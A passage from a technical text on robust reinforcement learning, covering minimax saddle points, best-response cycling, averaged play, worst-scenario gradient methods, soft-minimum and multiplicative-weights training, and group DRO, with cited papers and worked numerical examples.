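The return may also fail the condition on the adversary's side, since it can have several local minima across masses and frictions. Tanabe and colleagues note that the best max-min policy and its worst scenario may then not form a saddle point, and that simultaneous gradient steps by the two sides can fail to converge. They therefore keep several candidate scenarios during training. One is not enough in the two-scenario example, where A and B tie at θ = 0.375, because training on A alone raises θ and training on B alone lowers it.

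Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For memoryless policies and a closed, bounded, convex and rectangular scenario set, Grand-Clément proves that max-min and min-max are equal, even though the return over a whole episode can violate the second condition. The proof applies Sion's theorem to one state at a time, where the return from a single step is linear in the action probabilities and in the transition probabilities. It then combines the solutions, which requires both sides to choose independently in each state. A neural network policy can't do this because the same parameters determine its actions in every state.

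Mixing over whole networks avoids the problem. With a finite list of trained networks and a finite list of simulators, the returns form a table, and von Neumann's theorem guarantees a saddle point between a mix of networks and a mix of simulators. This saddle point gives no information about networks outside the list.

### Best responses that move away from the saddle point

A natural training procedure alternates between full best responses. It trains the policy until it is optimal for the current scenario, finds the worst scenario for the new policy, and repeats. This can fail even in a game that meets every condition on the shape of the return. Consider

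f(x, y) = −x² + y² + αxy,

where x maximises, y minimises, and α sets how strongly the two choices interact. For every α, the only saddle point is x = y = 0.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best responses x = αy/2 and y = −αx/2, so each response is α/2 times as large as the choice it responds to. With α = 3 and a start at y = 1, the sequence is x = 1.5, y = −2.25, x = −3.375, y ≈ 5.06, growing without limit. With α = 2 the values cycle between 1 and −1, and they approach zero only when α is below 2. *Improved Algorithms for Convex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2020) proves convergence for a broad class of games with weak interaction. For this game, its condition is α ≤ 1, which is stricter than necessary.

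Restricting the choices to a bounded range stops the growth, but the players still don't settle. If x and y must stay between −1 and 1 and α = 3, the players jump between the corners forever, and f alternates between 3 and −3 instead of reaching 0. The two-scenario game also cycles. The best response to B is action 2, whose worst scenario is A, and the best response to A is action 1, whose worst scenario is B again. The robust value is 0 at every stage.

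One remedy, analysed in *Saddle Point Optimization with Approximate Minimization Oracle* (Akimoto, 2021), is for both players to move only a fraction η of the distance towards their best responses. Rescaled to the game above, the condition for convergence is η < 8/(4 + α²). For α = 3 the limit is about 0.62, and the fastest choice, about 0.31, reduces the distance to the saddle point by 17 per cent per round. For α = 10 the limit is only 0.08.

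Akimoto simulated games of this type with up to 80 variables per player. No run succeeded with η at the limit, but every run succeeded with η about 20 per cent lower. Because the designer does not know α in practice, Akimoto adjusts η during the run, which took up to three times as many evaluations as using the best fixed value. By Akimoto's classification, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a method with a learned adversary, takes full steps and may need smaller ones.

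Small gradient steps can also fail to converge. We can rewrite the average return in the two-scenario game as

3.75 + 16(θ − 0.375)(q − 0.375).

Unlike f, this expression has no squared terms to pull either player back towards the saddle point. *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems* (2020) notes that in the game xy, which has the same form, gradient steps circle the saddle point without converging, whether the players move in turn or simultaneously. Training curves from such a game can oscillate indefinitely, and the final policy depends on when training stops.

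### Averaging over the rounds

Play that never settles can still yield a robust policy if we average over the rounds. Suppose training lasts T rounds, with policy π_t and scenario ω_t in round t, and let V be the average return over those rounds. The policy's hindsight regret is the average return that the best single policy would have earned against the same scenarios, minus V. The adversary's hindsight regret is V minus the lowest average return that a single scenario would have caused against the same policies. (Hindsight regret concerns a sequence of choices, unlike the regret of one policy in one scenario.)

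When we add the two, V cancels:

total = max over π of (1/T) Σ_t J(π, ω_t) − min over ω of (1/T) Σ_t J(π_t, ω).

Let M be the best guarantee available to any mix of policies. A mix that guarantees M in every scenario averages at least M against the scenarios played, and the best single policy averages at least as much as any mix, so the first term is at least M. The second term is the robust value of the mix that uses each π_t equally often. This mix therefore guarantees at least M minus the total hindsight regret. If each player has a hindsight regret of 0.05 in the two-scenario game, the mix guarantees at least 3.65.

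The averaged policy and the averaged scenarios are also close to a saddle point, because neither side can gain more than the total by changing alone. The argument doesn't require the return to be concave or convex, so it also covers neural networks if their training achieves low hindsight regret.

Averaging does not help without that condition. In the cycle of full best responses, the policy takes each action half the time, so its average is θ = 0.5, which guarantees 3 instead of 3.75. The policy earns 0 in every round, while always taking action 1 would have earned 5 on average, so its hindsight regret is 5. To keep hindsight regret low, a player has to consider the whole record instead of only the opponent's last move. The adversary can do this with a rule that adjusts scenario weights gradually.

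For networks, "averaged play" means saving the network from each round, drawing one at random at the start of each episode, and using it until the episode ends. The expected return in each scenario is then the average of the saved networks' returns. Averaging the networks' parameters or drawing a new network at every step would not guarantee this. For example, if one network steers left around a post and another steers right, a robot that keeps switching between them may hit the post.

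The guarantee also depends on repeated draws that the adversary cannot predict. If a manufacturer draws one network and installs it in every robot, the fleet may have a robust value of 0.

*Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2023) is an early application of no-regret dynamics to robust Markov decision processes. In each round, the policy player uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the record of past rounds and picks the policy that does best on the result. The adversary then searches for the worst transition table for that policy. If the adversary always finds the true worst case, its hindsight regret is at most zero, so only the policy player's regret matters. Guha derives a combined regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, apart from errors in the two searches.

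Guha tested the method on a five-by-five grid with eight sets of transition tables. The worst-case return improved at roughly the predicted rate, about as fast as with an earlier method, double-loop robust policy gradient. A grid with 25 states is much simpler than a robot simulator. Guha also acknowledges that the method outputs a series of policies rather than a single robust one.

Guha also states that the scenario set only has to be convex, but convexity alone does not guarantee that a gradient search finds the worst table. Suppose a process with two states gives a reward of 1 whenever it changes state, and at each step moves to state 1 with probability p, whatever its current state. The tables for p from 0 to 1 form a convex set. If the process starts in state 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is (1 − p)(1 + 18p). The worst case is p = 1, with a return of 0, but a gradient search that starts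 below about p = 0.47 ends at p = 0, where the return is 1.

The random noise also keeps hindsight regret low only if the adversary cannot see its effect before replying. In Guha's algorithm, the adversary replies to the policy that the noise has already selected. In the two-scenario game that policy is always θ = 0 or θ = 1, so the adversary can hold the return to 0 in every round. Neither action does better against the past scenarios when B makes up about 62.5 per cent of them. Since B is the reply to action 1, the averaged policy has θ = 0.625 and guarantees a return of only 2.25.

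### When a language model writes both sides

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to write both the policies and the environments as Python programs. The tasks are mazes with locked doors, two-dimensional navigation around obstacles, and driving in a simulated town. Each round has four steps:

1. The model proposes several changes to the current policy, and the system keeps the version that does best in the newest environment.
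2. The system runs every saved policy in every saved environment, with 100 episodes per pair, and records the average scores in a table.
3. A linear program finds the mix of policies with the highest worst-case score in that table.
4. The model proposes several changes to the newest environment, and the system keeps the version in which the mix scores lowest.

At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the mix and uses it throughout, as in averaged play. But the weights come from solving the game in the table, so a policy that doesn't improve the mix's worst-case performance can get a weight of zero.

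Sygkounas and colleagues compared this mix with the latest policy alone and with an equal mix of all policies. As the environments became harder, the latest policy often failed in earlier ones, while the optimised mix performed better across the whole collection. The optimised mix's advantage is partly by construction, because the linear program maximises the worst score over those same environments. Tests in standard environments outside the collection give more independent evidence. The table shows average scores over two runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

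| Test environment | Latest policy | Equal mix | Optimised mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in an unseen town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The optimised mix clearly beat the equal mix, which keeps using weak early policies. Its advantage over the latest policy is much less certain. The two tied in all three mazes, which were easier than the generated ones, and their difference of 0.09 in driving is about as large as the variation between runs.

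The gradual increase in difficulty mattered more. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked the model to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain, it consistently failed. With the weaker GPT-4.1, the environments and policies were simpler, but the optimised mix still did better than the latest policy in the single run they report.

The mix is optimal only for the policies and environments in the table. In each round the adversary chooses among a few variants of the newest environment, and hand-written checks exclude those that no policy could solve. Every policy in the mix can still fail in an environment that the model never generates.

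## Updating the policy on its current worst scenario

Keeping a collection of saved policies takes storage, and the agent has to draw one of them for every episode. A simpler method trains a single policy on whichever scenario is currently its worst. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the policy in every scenario on the list and estimate its returns.
2. Pick the scenario with the lowest estimate.
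3. Take one policy-gradient step on that scenario, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ, ω).

The policy changes only slightly before the next scenario is selected, so the loop avoids the large jumps of full best responses. The step size, the accuracy of the selection and the shape of the returns determine whether the loop finds the policy with the highest robust value.

### Danskin's theorem and ties

A change in θ affects the robust value R(θ) by changing the return in each scenario and possibly by changing which scenario is the worst. The gradient step leaves out the second effect. Danskin's theorem justifies this when θ has a unique worst scenario ω\*, because the gradient of R at θ then equals the gradient of J(θ, ω\*) with ω\* held fixed. The theorem assumes that the scenario set is closed and bounded, and that the returns and their gradients vary continuously.

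If one scenario in a finite list is strictly worse than all others, it remains the worst after any small enough change in θ, so R(θ) and J(θ, ω\*) are equal near the current θ and have the same gradient there. In a continuous set, the worst scenario can shift with every change in the policy, but a small shift makes almost no difference to the return. For example, if J(θ, ω) = θ + (ω − θ)², the worst scenario is ω = θ, which moves with the policy, and R(θ) = θ has slope 1. If we hold ω at that value, the slope of J with respect to θ is also 1, because the squared term is flat at its minimum.

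When several scenarios tie for worst, R has a kink and no single gradient. As θ moves away from the kink, R changes at the lowest of the tied scenarios' slopes in the direction of movement, because the scenario with that slope becomes the worst case. In the two-scenario example, A and B tie at θ = 0.375, where their returns have slopes of 10 and −6. Raising θ from there lowers R at a rate of 6, and lowering θ lowers R at a rate of 10. The kink is therefore the maximum of R, but a gradient step on either scenario moves the policy away from it.

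At such a maximum, some weighted average of the tied gradients is zero. Here the weights are the adversary's hardest mix, 0.375 on A and 0.625 on B. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that the weighted averages of the tied gradients are exactly the subgradients of the worst-case objective. Subgradients are the standard substitute for a gradient at a kink. The loop above is a subgradient method that always puts all the weight on one scenario.

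### Oscillation around the kink

With a step size of 0.01, a step on A raises θ by 0.10 and a step on B lowers it by 0.06. Training starts at θ = 0.30 and proceeds as follows.

| θ | Return in A | Return in B | Worst scenario | Next θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 4.20 | A | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 3.60 | B | 0.34 |
| 0.34 | 3.40 | 3.96 | A | 0.44 |
| 0.44 | 4.40 | 3.36 | B | 0.38 |
| 0.38 | 3.80 | 3.72 | B | 0.32 |
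| 0.32 | 3.20 | 4.08 | A | 0.42 |

The next values are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.40, and then the policy repeats the same eight values forever. Its robust value varies between 3.2 and 3.72 and never reaches 3.75. Three of the eight steps use A and five use B, because the rises of 0.10 and the falls of 0.06 have to cancel. A's share is therefore 0.375, the same as in the hardest mix.

A smaller step narrows the oscillation. Once θ has reached the kink, it stays between 0.375 − 6α and 0.375 + 10α, and its robust value stays within 60α of the best. The loss is therefore at most 0.6 for α = 0.01 and 0.06 for α = 0.001, but the smaller step needs ten times as many rounds to cover the same distance.

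Shrinking the steps during training combines fast early progress with a small final error. If the step size in round t is 0.01/√t, the policy goes through 0.30, 0.40, 0.358, 0.415, 0.385 and 0.358. Its robust value is within 0.06 of the best after 100 rounds and within 0.006 after 10,000. The steps can also shrink too fast. If training starts at θ = 0 and halves the step size every round, the steps add up to only 0.2, so the policy never reaches 0.375.

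Averaging the eight repeating values of θ also helps. Their mean, 0.39, has a robust value of 3.66, which is higher than that of seven of the eight. We can average θ directly here because the returns are linear in it. With neural networks, the averaging argument applies instead to picking one of the saved networks at random.

### How accurate the selection must be

With many scenarios or noisy estimates, the selector will often pick a scenario that is bad but not the worst. If the returns are concave in θ, such errors do limited damage. Suppose that in every round t the selected scenario ω_t has a return at most δ above the lowest:

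J(θ_t, ω_t) ≤ R(θ_t) + δ.

Let θ\* be the policy with the highest robust value, g_t the gradient used in round t, and G an upper limit on the length of all gradients. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

R(θ\*) ≤ J(θ\*, ω_t) ≤ J(θ_t, ω_t) + g_t·(θ\* − θ_t) ≤ R(θ_t) + δ + g_t·(θ\* − θ_t).

The policy's shortfall in round t, R(θ\*) − R(θ_t), is therefore at most δ + g_t·(θ\* − θ_t). If the product g_t·(θ\* − θ_t) is large, the gradient points towards θ\*, and the step brings the policy closer to it. With d_t as the distance between θ_t and θ\*, expanding the square gives

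d²_{t+1} ≤ d²_t − 2α g_t·(θ\* − θ_t) + α²G².

This also holds if we have to clip θ to a permitted range such as 0 to 1, because clipping never increases the distance to a point inside the range. We now solve for the product and average over T rounds. All the distances cancel except the first and the last, so the average shortfall is at most

δ + d₁²/(2αT) + αG²/2.

The minimum of several concave functions is concave, so the robust value of the averaged θ is at least the average robust value of the iterates, and the bound applies to it too. The terms containing α are the usual optimisation error, which would remain even with a perfect selector. In the two-scenario example, G is 10 and d₁ is at most 1, so 10,000 steps of size 0.001 make the optimisation error at most 0.1, and imperfect selection adds at most δ.

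The actual loss can come close to δ. A selector that picks B whenever B's return is within δ of the worst switches from A to B at θ = 0.375 − δ/16 instead of 0.375. The robust value at the earlier switch is 3.75 − 0.625δ, a loss of 0.625δ. If A's return were much steeper than B's, the loss would be almost δ.

A selector can achieve a given δ without using the robust value. If every estimated return is within δ/2 of the true one, the scenario with the lowest estimate has a true return within δ of the worst. If δ varies between rounds, the bound holds with the average δ, so rough selection in a few early rounds loosens the bound only slightly.

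### Random mistakes

Suppose instead that the selector picks the wrong one of the two scenarios with probability p, independently in each round. Above the kink B is the worst scenario, and the expected slope of the update is

−6(1 − p) + 10p = 16p − 6,

which is negative only if p is below 0.375. Below the kink the expected slope is 10(1 − p) − 6p = 10 − 16p, which is positive if p is below 0.625.

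When p is below 0.375, θ therefore still drifts towards the robust policy from both sides, but more slowly than with a perfect selector. At p = 0.2, for example, the pull from above falls from 6 to 2.8. When p is between 0.375 and 0.625, θ drifts up on both sides and ends at 1, where the robust value is 0. This range includes p = 0.5, where the selector picks at random and training is the same as domain randomisation with equal weights. When p is above 0.625, θ moves away from the robust policy and ends at 0 or 1, depending mainly on where it started.

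Real selectors make most of their mistakes near a tie. With 30 episodes per scenario, noise in the estimates leads to the wrong choice about 3 per cent of the time at θ = 0.5 but about 35 per cent of the time at θ = 0.40. The error rate exceeds 37.5 per cent even closer to the kink, and the drift then reverses. With very small steps, θ would therefore settle near 0.40, with a robust value of about 3.6. More episodes would bring θ closer to 0.375.

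Neither result applies directly to neural networks. The proof needs concavity to bound the return of the distant policy θ\* using the gradient at θ_t. A network's return is not concave in its parameters, so the gradient is reliable only for nearby policies. The argument about random mistakes relies on θ being a single number, so that a correct step can undo a wrong one. With thousands of parameters, a wrong step can push the network towards a poor local optimum that later correct steps do not lead it out of.

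### A convergence proof and its refutation

Even if a policy uses no neural network and has a separate probability for every action in every state, its return over a long episode is generally not concave in those probabilities. With a single known scenario, however, any policy that no small change can improve is globally optimal, provided that episodes can start in any state. Researchers call this property gradient dominance.

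In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) set out to extend the property to the worst case. The inner loop of their method searches for a transition table within a given tolerance of the worst, and the outer loop then takes one policy-gradient step on that table. Each round multiplies the tolerance by at most the discount factor, so the early searches can be quick. They claimed that, for any closed and bounded scenario set, the method comes within ε of the best robust value after a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε⁴. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many updates. For convex rectangular sets, the inner loop can also follow the gradient, in a number of steps proportional to the inverse square of the tolerance.

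Wang and colleagues compared the method with robust value iteration on 50 random problems for each setting. The error fell towards zero on sets that were rectangular by state and action, and results were similar on sets that were rectangular only by state. In an inventory problem, the method's policy had a much better worst case than a policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient.

Kitamura and colleagues refuted the general claim in 2026 with a counterexample that has only two scenarios. Both have two ordinary states, X and Y, and a penalty state, and leaving the penalty state incurs a penalty of 1. In scenario 1, action 1 leads to X from either ordinary state. Action 2 leads from X to the penalty state and from Y back to Y. The penalty state leads to Y. Scenario 2 is the same with X and Y swapped. Episodes start in X or Y with probability 0.45 each and in the penalty state with probability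 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

A policy that always takes action 1 incurs a penalty only when it starts in the penalty state, so its expected cost is 0.1 in both scenarios. A policy that always takes action 2 also incurs one when it starts in the wrong ordinary state, so its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505. The second policy is worse, but every small change to it raises the higher of its two scenario costs. Occasionally taking action 1 in X only delays the penalty in scenario 1, but in scenario 2 X is the safe state, and leaving it risks another penalty. For each unit of probability moved to action 1 in X, the cost initially falls by about 0.04 in scenario 1 and rises by about 7.3 in scenario 2. The same happens in Y with the scenarios reversed. A worst-scenario gradient method that starts at this policy therefore stays close to it if its steps are small.

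The original proof bounds a quantity that is never negative by one that is never positive, and this inequality can hold only if the policy is already optimal. An earlier paper by Kitamura and different co-authors contains a related mistake. Kitamura and colleagues also list *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) among the works that assume the property in cases where it fails. That paper extended the double-loop method to policies that use softmax, the usual way of turning a network's outputs into action probabilities.

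Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy for a finite list of scenarios is NP-hard, although evaluating a policy on such a list is easy. Unless P = NP, no fast method can therefore find such a policy for every finite list. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, total costs range from 0 to 10, and the proof covers every permitted error below about 3.6.

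### Where convergence still holds

Kitamura and colleagues restore the 1/ε⁴ rate under either of two conditions, again assuming that episodes can start in any state. The first is that every policy has a unique worst transition table. The second is that one of the tied worst scenarios gives an expected return at least as low as the others do, after every action in every state. Improving the policy in that scenario then improves it in all the tied scenarios. Either condition rules out the conflict between X and Y.

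Problems in which only the rewards are uncertain meet the first condition, and sets that are rectangular by state and action meet the second. A designer can also make the worst case unique by penalising the adversary for moving away from a reference table, although this changes the objective. The question is open for sets that are rectangular only by state, although Grand-Clément shows that robust value iteration solves the problem when these sets are also convex, closed and bounded.

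These rates describe how the work grows, but they are a poor guide to actual running times. The full bound also grows with (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9. For an ordinary Markov decision process, the number of updates is proportional to 1/ε.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) made the search for the worst table practical for one important kind of non-rectangular set. The set contains all tables within a fixed total distance of a reference table, so an adversary that changes one state a lot can change the others less. Kumar and colleagues divide this set into infinitely many sets that are rectangular by state and action, one for each way of sharing out the total distance. In each one, the worst table has a known simple form, which reduces the search to a much smaller problem. The method assumes that the total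 distance is small enough for all tables to be valid. However, Kumar and colleagues take their 1/ε⁴ rate for policy training from Wang, Ho and Petrik, so it now lacks a proof unless the set meets one of the two conditions.

Policies with memory can also avoid the difficulty if the goal is long-run average reward. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that a learning algorithm can serve as a robust optimal policy if its total loss, compared with the best policy for the true scenario, grows more slowly than time. Its average loss then approaches zero, but the losses during learning would still matter in a short or discounted episode.

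*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) deals with ties directly. For each state and action, its scenario set starts from a reference distribution over next states. The adversary has a fixed allowance for moving probability to other next states, and moving it further uses more of the allowance. The set is rectangular by state and action, and episodes have a fixed number of steps.

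For finite problems, the exact method finds all combinations of transitions that are within a tolerance ζ of the worst at every step. It then uses a linear program to find the direction that maximises the smallest slope over these combinations. If that slope exceeds ζ, the method moves the policy in this direction; otherwise, it reduces ζ. Because each policy update accounts for all the near-worst combinations, the robust value never falls. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ζ², the method reaches a policy from which no direction raises the return by more than ζ per unit in all the near-worst combinations. This policy need not be globally optimal. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which limits the exact method to small cases.

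Hafsi and colleagues used the same derivatives to train a policy for a betting game. After seeing the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, the player bets that the next ten tosses will have more heads or fewer, or abstains. With no allowance for uncertainty, the policy bets unless it has seen exactly 5 heads. With an allowance of 0.5 it abstains between 3 and 7 heads, and with an allowance of 1 it abstains between 2 and 8. With an allowance of 2 it never bets, so it earns nothing even if the coin is fair.

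*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of simulators with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. The adversary can choose a new mixture of the simulators in each state, which makes the set rectangular. The method alternates between estimating a policy's robust values and improving the policy. The number of simulated samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds only up to the error of the linear approximation of the values, and it also protects against combinations that match none of the simulators.

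### A direct implementation for hidden models

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to long lists of fixed scenarios. A hidden-model POMDP is another name for a multi-environment POMDP, and each model is one environment. In a small example, a robot has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. A policy optimised for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two cases. The robust policy has at most a 2 per cent probability of hitting it in each of the three cases.

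The policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory nodes. Given the current node and observation, it draws an action and the next node, so training determines both how to act and what to remember. The algorithm, RFPG, works as follows:

1. An existing solver runs briefly on a sample of the models to determine how many memory nodes the policy needs. The policy's parameters start at random values.
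2. A verification tool, PAYNT, finds the model in which the current policy has its lowest expected return.
3. If this robust value is the highest so far, the algorithm saves the policy.
4. The policy takes ten gradient steps on the worst model, and the algorithm returns to the search.
5. When the time runs out, the algorithm returns the best saved policy.

The search is exact, even though it does not evaluate the models one by one. Models on the same list often share most of their transitions. For example, an obstacle in one cell does not affect moves elsewhere on the grid. The algorithm stores each distinct effect of an action only once, which gives PAYNT a compact description of the whole list.

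The gradients are exact too, because the algorithm computes them from linear equations instead of sampled episodes. The step size is 0.1, and momentum carries 90 per cent of each update over to the next, even when the worst model changes.

Taking ten steps on the same model requires fewer searches but causes more overshoot. In the two-scenario example, ten steps of 0.01 on A would take θ from 0.30 to 1. Galesloot and colleagues chose ten steps so that the search would take at most 75 per cent of the computing time. They acknowledge that the robust value can fall between rounds, so the algorithm keeps the best policy found. They do not guarantee a global optimum.

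They tested RFPG on six problems with up to 131,000 models. Obstacles and Avoid are grid tasks with fixed and moving obstacles respectively. Network schedules data packets, Rover plans tasks for a Mars rover with a limited battery, and Power manages the energy use of an electronic component. The four baselines used two solvers in two ways. Each solver optimised a separate policy for every model and kept the one with the highest robust value, and each also optimised a policy for the average over all models. The baselines could not handle the full lists, so they trained on ten sampled models. RFPG trained once on the same ten models and once on the full list. Each run had an hour, and the results are averages over ten samples.

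The table shows robust values on the full list, scaled so that RFPG with all the models scores 1. Higher is better.

| Problem | Models | Best baseline (ten models) | RFPG (ten models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
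| Power | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The comparison between the two columns of results is fairer because both methods had the same ten models. RFPG did better than the best baseline on five of the six problems, but the difference was small on most of them and large only on Power. The standard errors on Avoid were about 0.4. Training on the full list improved results further on the three problems with the most models, where ten samples are least likely to include the hardest cases.

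In one sample from the 8 × 8 grid, a policy that gradient ascent had fitted to a single model returned −24 in that model, −232 in the worst of the ten models and −431 in the worst on the full list. A policy trained by gradient ascent on the average of the ten models returned between −37 and −173 across them. RFPG's policy returned between −94 and −149 on the same ten, giving up return in the easy models to gain some in the hard ones.

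Galesloot and colleagues also replaced the search with a random choice of model in each round, a form of domain randomisation. The results were only slightly worse on Network, but on Power the robust value was much lower and fluctuated strongly during training. With 131,000 models, a random draw will seldom pick one of the few that limit the robust value.

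## Weighting hard scenarios more heavily

Training only on the current worst scenario ignores returns in the others, and one unlucky batch of episodes can switch the training to a different scenario. The policy can instead train on every scenario in each round, with more weight on those where it does badly, so that the weights change gradually with the returns.

### The soft minimum

Suppose there are K scenarios, and the current policy has expected returns J₁, …, J_K in them. Their soft minimum is

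S = −τ log[(1/K) Σ_k exp(−J_k/τ)],

where log is the natural logarithm and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The exponential makes low returns count for much more than high ones, and the logarithm converts the result back to the scale of the returns. As τ approaches 0, S approaches the lowest return. As τ grows, S approaches the ordinary average.

Let m be the lowest return. No exponential exceeds exp(−m/τ), so their mean doesn't either. The mean is also at least exp(−m/τ)/K, because one of the K terms equals exp(−m/τ) and the others are positive. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −τ reverses both inequalities:

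m ≤ S ≤ m + τ log K.

The policy with the highest soft minimum therefore has a robust value within τ log K of the best.

Differentiating S gives a weighted sum of the scenarios' gradients, ∇S = Σ_k w_k ∇J_k, with weights

w_k = exp(−J_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−J_j/τ).

A gradient step on the soft minimum is thus an ordinary policy-gradient step on a weighted mix of scenarios. An adversary that minimises the weighted average return plus a penalty for unequal weights would choose the same weights. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights. This divergence is 0 when the weights are equal and log K when one scenario has all the weight.

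In the two-scenario example, the policy at θ = 0.5 earns 5 in A and 3 in B. The table shows the weights at two temperatures and the policy that maximises the soft minimum at each.

| τ | Weight on A at θ = 0.5 | Weight on B at θ = 0.5 | Soft minimum at θ = 0.5 | Best θ for the soft minimum | Robust value of that θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 3.57 | 0.407 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 3.88 | 0.503 | 2.98 |

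The two slopes balance when A has a weight of 0.375, as in the hardest mix, which happens at θ = 0.375 + 0.032τ. Soft-minimum weights change with θ and return it to this value whenever it drifts, unlike weights fixed at the hardest mix. Above a temperature of about 20, the best θ is 1, the same as under domain randomisation.

A low temperature brings the optimum closer to the robust policy, but makes the optimum harder to reach. With a step size of 0.01, the worst-scenario loop kept oscillating, and its robust value ranged between 3.2 and 3.72. Steps of the same size on the soft minimum converge if τ is above 0.3. At τ = 0.4, for example, they converge to θ = 0.388, where the robust value is 3.67. Below 0.3, the weights change so sharply near the tie that the steps overshoot again.

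### Multiplicative weights

Soft-minimum weights depend only on the current policy's returns. The multiplicative-weights method also takes account of earlier policies:

1. Give every scenario a weight of 1/K.
2. Train a policy on the weighted mix and save it.
3. Estimate the policy's return in every scenario.
4. Multiply each scenario's weight by exp(−ηJ), where J is that return and η is a small positive number.
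5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 reduces the weights of low-return scenarios the least, so their share of the total grows. After t rounds, a scenario's weight is proportional to exp(−η × the sum of its returns so far). This is the soft-minimum formula applied to average returns, with a temperature of 1/(ηt). A persistent difference in returns between scenarios therefore affects the weights more as training continues.

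In the two-scenario example, let η = 0.01 and suppose step 2 always finds the best policy for the mix. With equal weights that policy is θ = 1, which earns 10 in A and 0 in B, so A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.475. After six such rounds A's weight is 0.354, below the threshold of 0.375, and the best policy becomes θ = 0. From then on, training selects action 1 three times for every five times it selects action 2.

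Each saved policy has a robust value of 0 on its own. But 41 of the first 100 policies choose action 1, so drawing one of the 100 at random for each episode guarantees 3.54. With 1,000 policies, the guarantee is 3.73. When training responded only to the latest worst scenario, drawing uniformly from the saved policies guaranteed 3.

### When training is only approximately optimal

Chen, Lucier and colleagues proved in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) that this procedure works even if returns are not concave in the policy's parameters. If a training method comes close to the best result on any weighted mix of scenarios, combining it with multiplicative weights produces a randomised policy whose worst-case return is close to the best possible.

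Let M be the highest return that any randomised policy can guarantee, and suppose each round of training comes within δ of the best average return for that round's mix of scenarios. As in the argument for averaged play, the best single policy for any mix earns at least M on it, so the policy trained in each round earns at least M − δ on that round's mix. Multiplicative weights keep the adversary's hindsight regret below some small ε, so no scenario's average return over the saved policies is more than ε below the average that training earned across rounds. Choosing uniformly at random among the saved policies therefore guarantees an expected return of at least M − δ − ε in every scenario.

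If all returns lie in a range of width D, the bound of Chen and colleagues gives ε = D√(2 log K / T) after T rounds, with a suitable η. For two scenarios, a range of 10 and 1,000 rounds, ε is 0.37. Going from 10 scenarios to 1,000 only triples the rounds needed for the same ε, but each round requires estimating 100 times as many returns.

The policy needs no hindsight-regret guarantee of its own, because it is trained after the weights are set. In Guha's method, the adversary responded last, which could undo the benefit of the policy's random noise. But the weighting method's guarantee depends on the neural network being within δ of the best policy for every mix of scenarios, which nobody can check. If training gets stuck in a poor local optimum, δ is large and the guarantee is weak.

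Chen and colleagues state the main result for losses and a proportional error. *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018) uses multiplicative weights to prove a counterpart for rewards. If an algorithm obtains a fraction α of the best reward on the weighted problems, the randomised solution obtains nearly the same fraction of the best worst-case reward. Randomisation matters because finding a comparable single solution is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect optimiser for every weighted problem, as Chen and colleagues also show.

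The method was tested on images of handwritten digits with four sets of four corruptions, such as shrinking or altered backgrounds. It clearly beat training on one corruption, alternating between corruptions, and using equal weights throughout. After 50 rounds, averaging the saved networks' predictions gave worst-case losses of 0.19 to 0.34, compared with 1.25 to 1.31 for drawing one network at random. Averaging predictions is safe because the loss is convex in them, but averaging actions is not generally safe.

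### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Much of the practical experience with adaptive weights comes from classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which divides training data into known groups and minimises the loss in the worst one. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 bird photographs show waterbirds on land. A network trained for average accuracy relied partly on the background, so it scored 97.3 per cent overall but 60.0 per cent in its worst group.

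Their algorithm alternates between updating a group's weight and updating the network. It multiplies the weight by the exponential of a small number times the group's loss, then takes a gradient step on the network, scaled by the new weight. An earlier method that picked the worst group in each round was unstable in some of their tests.

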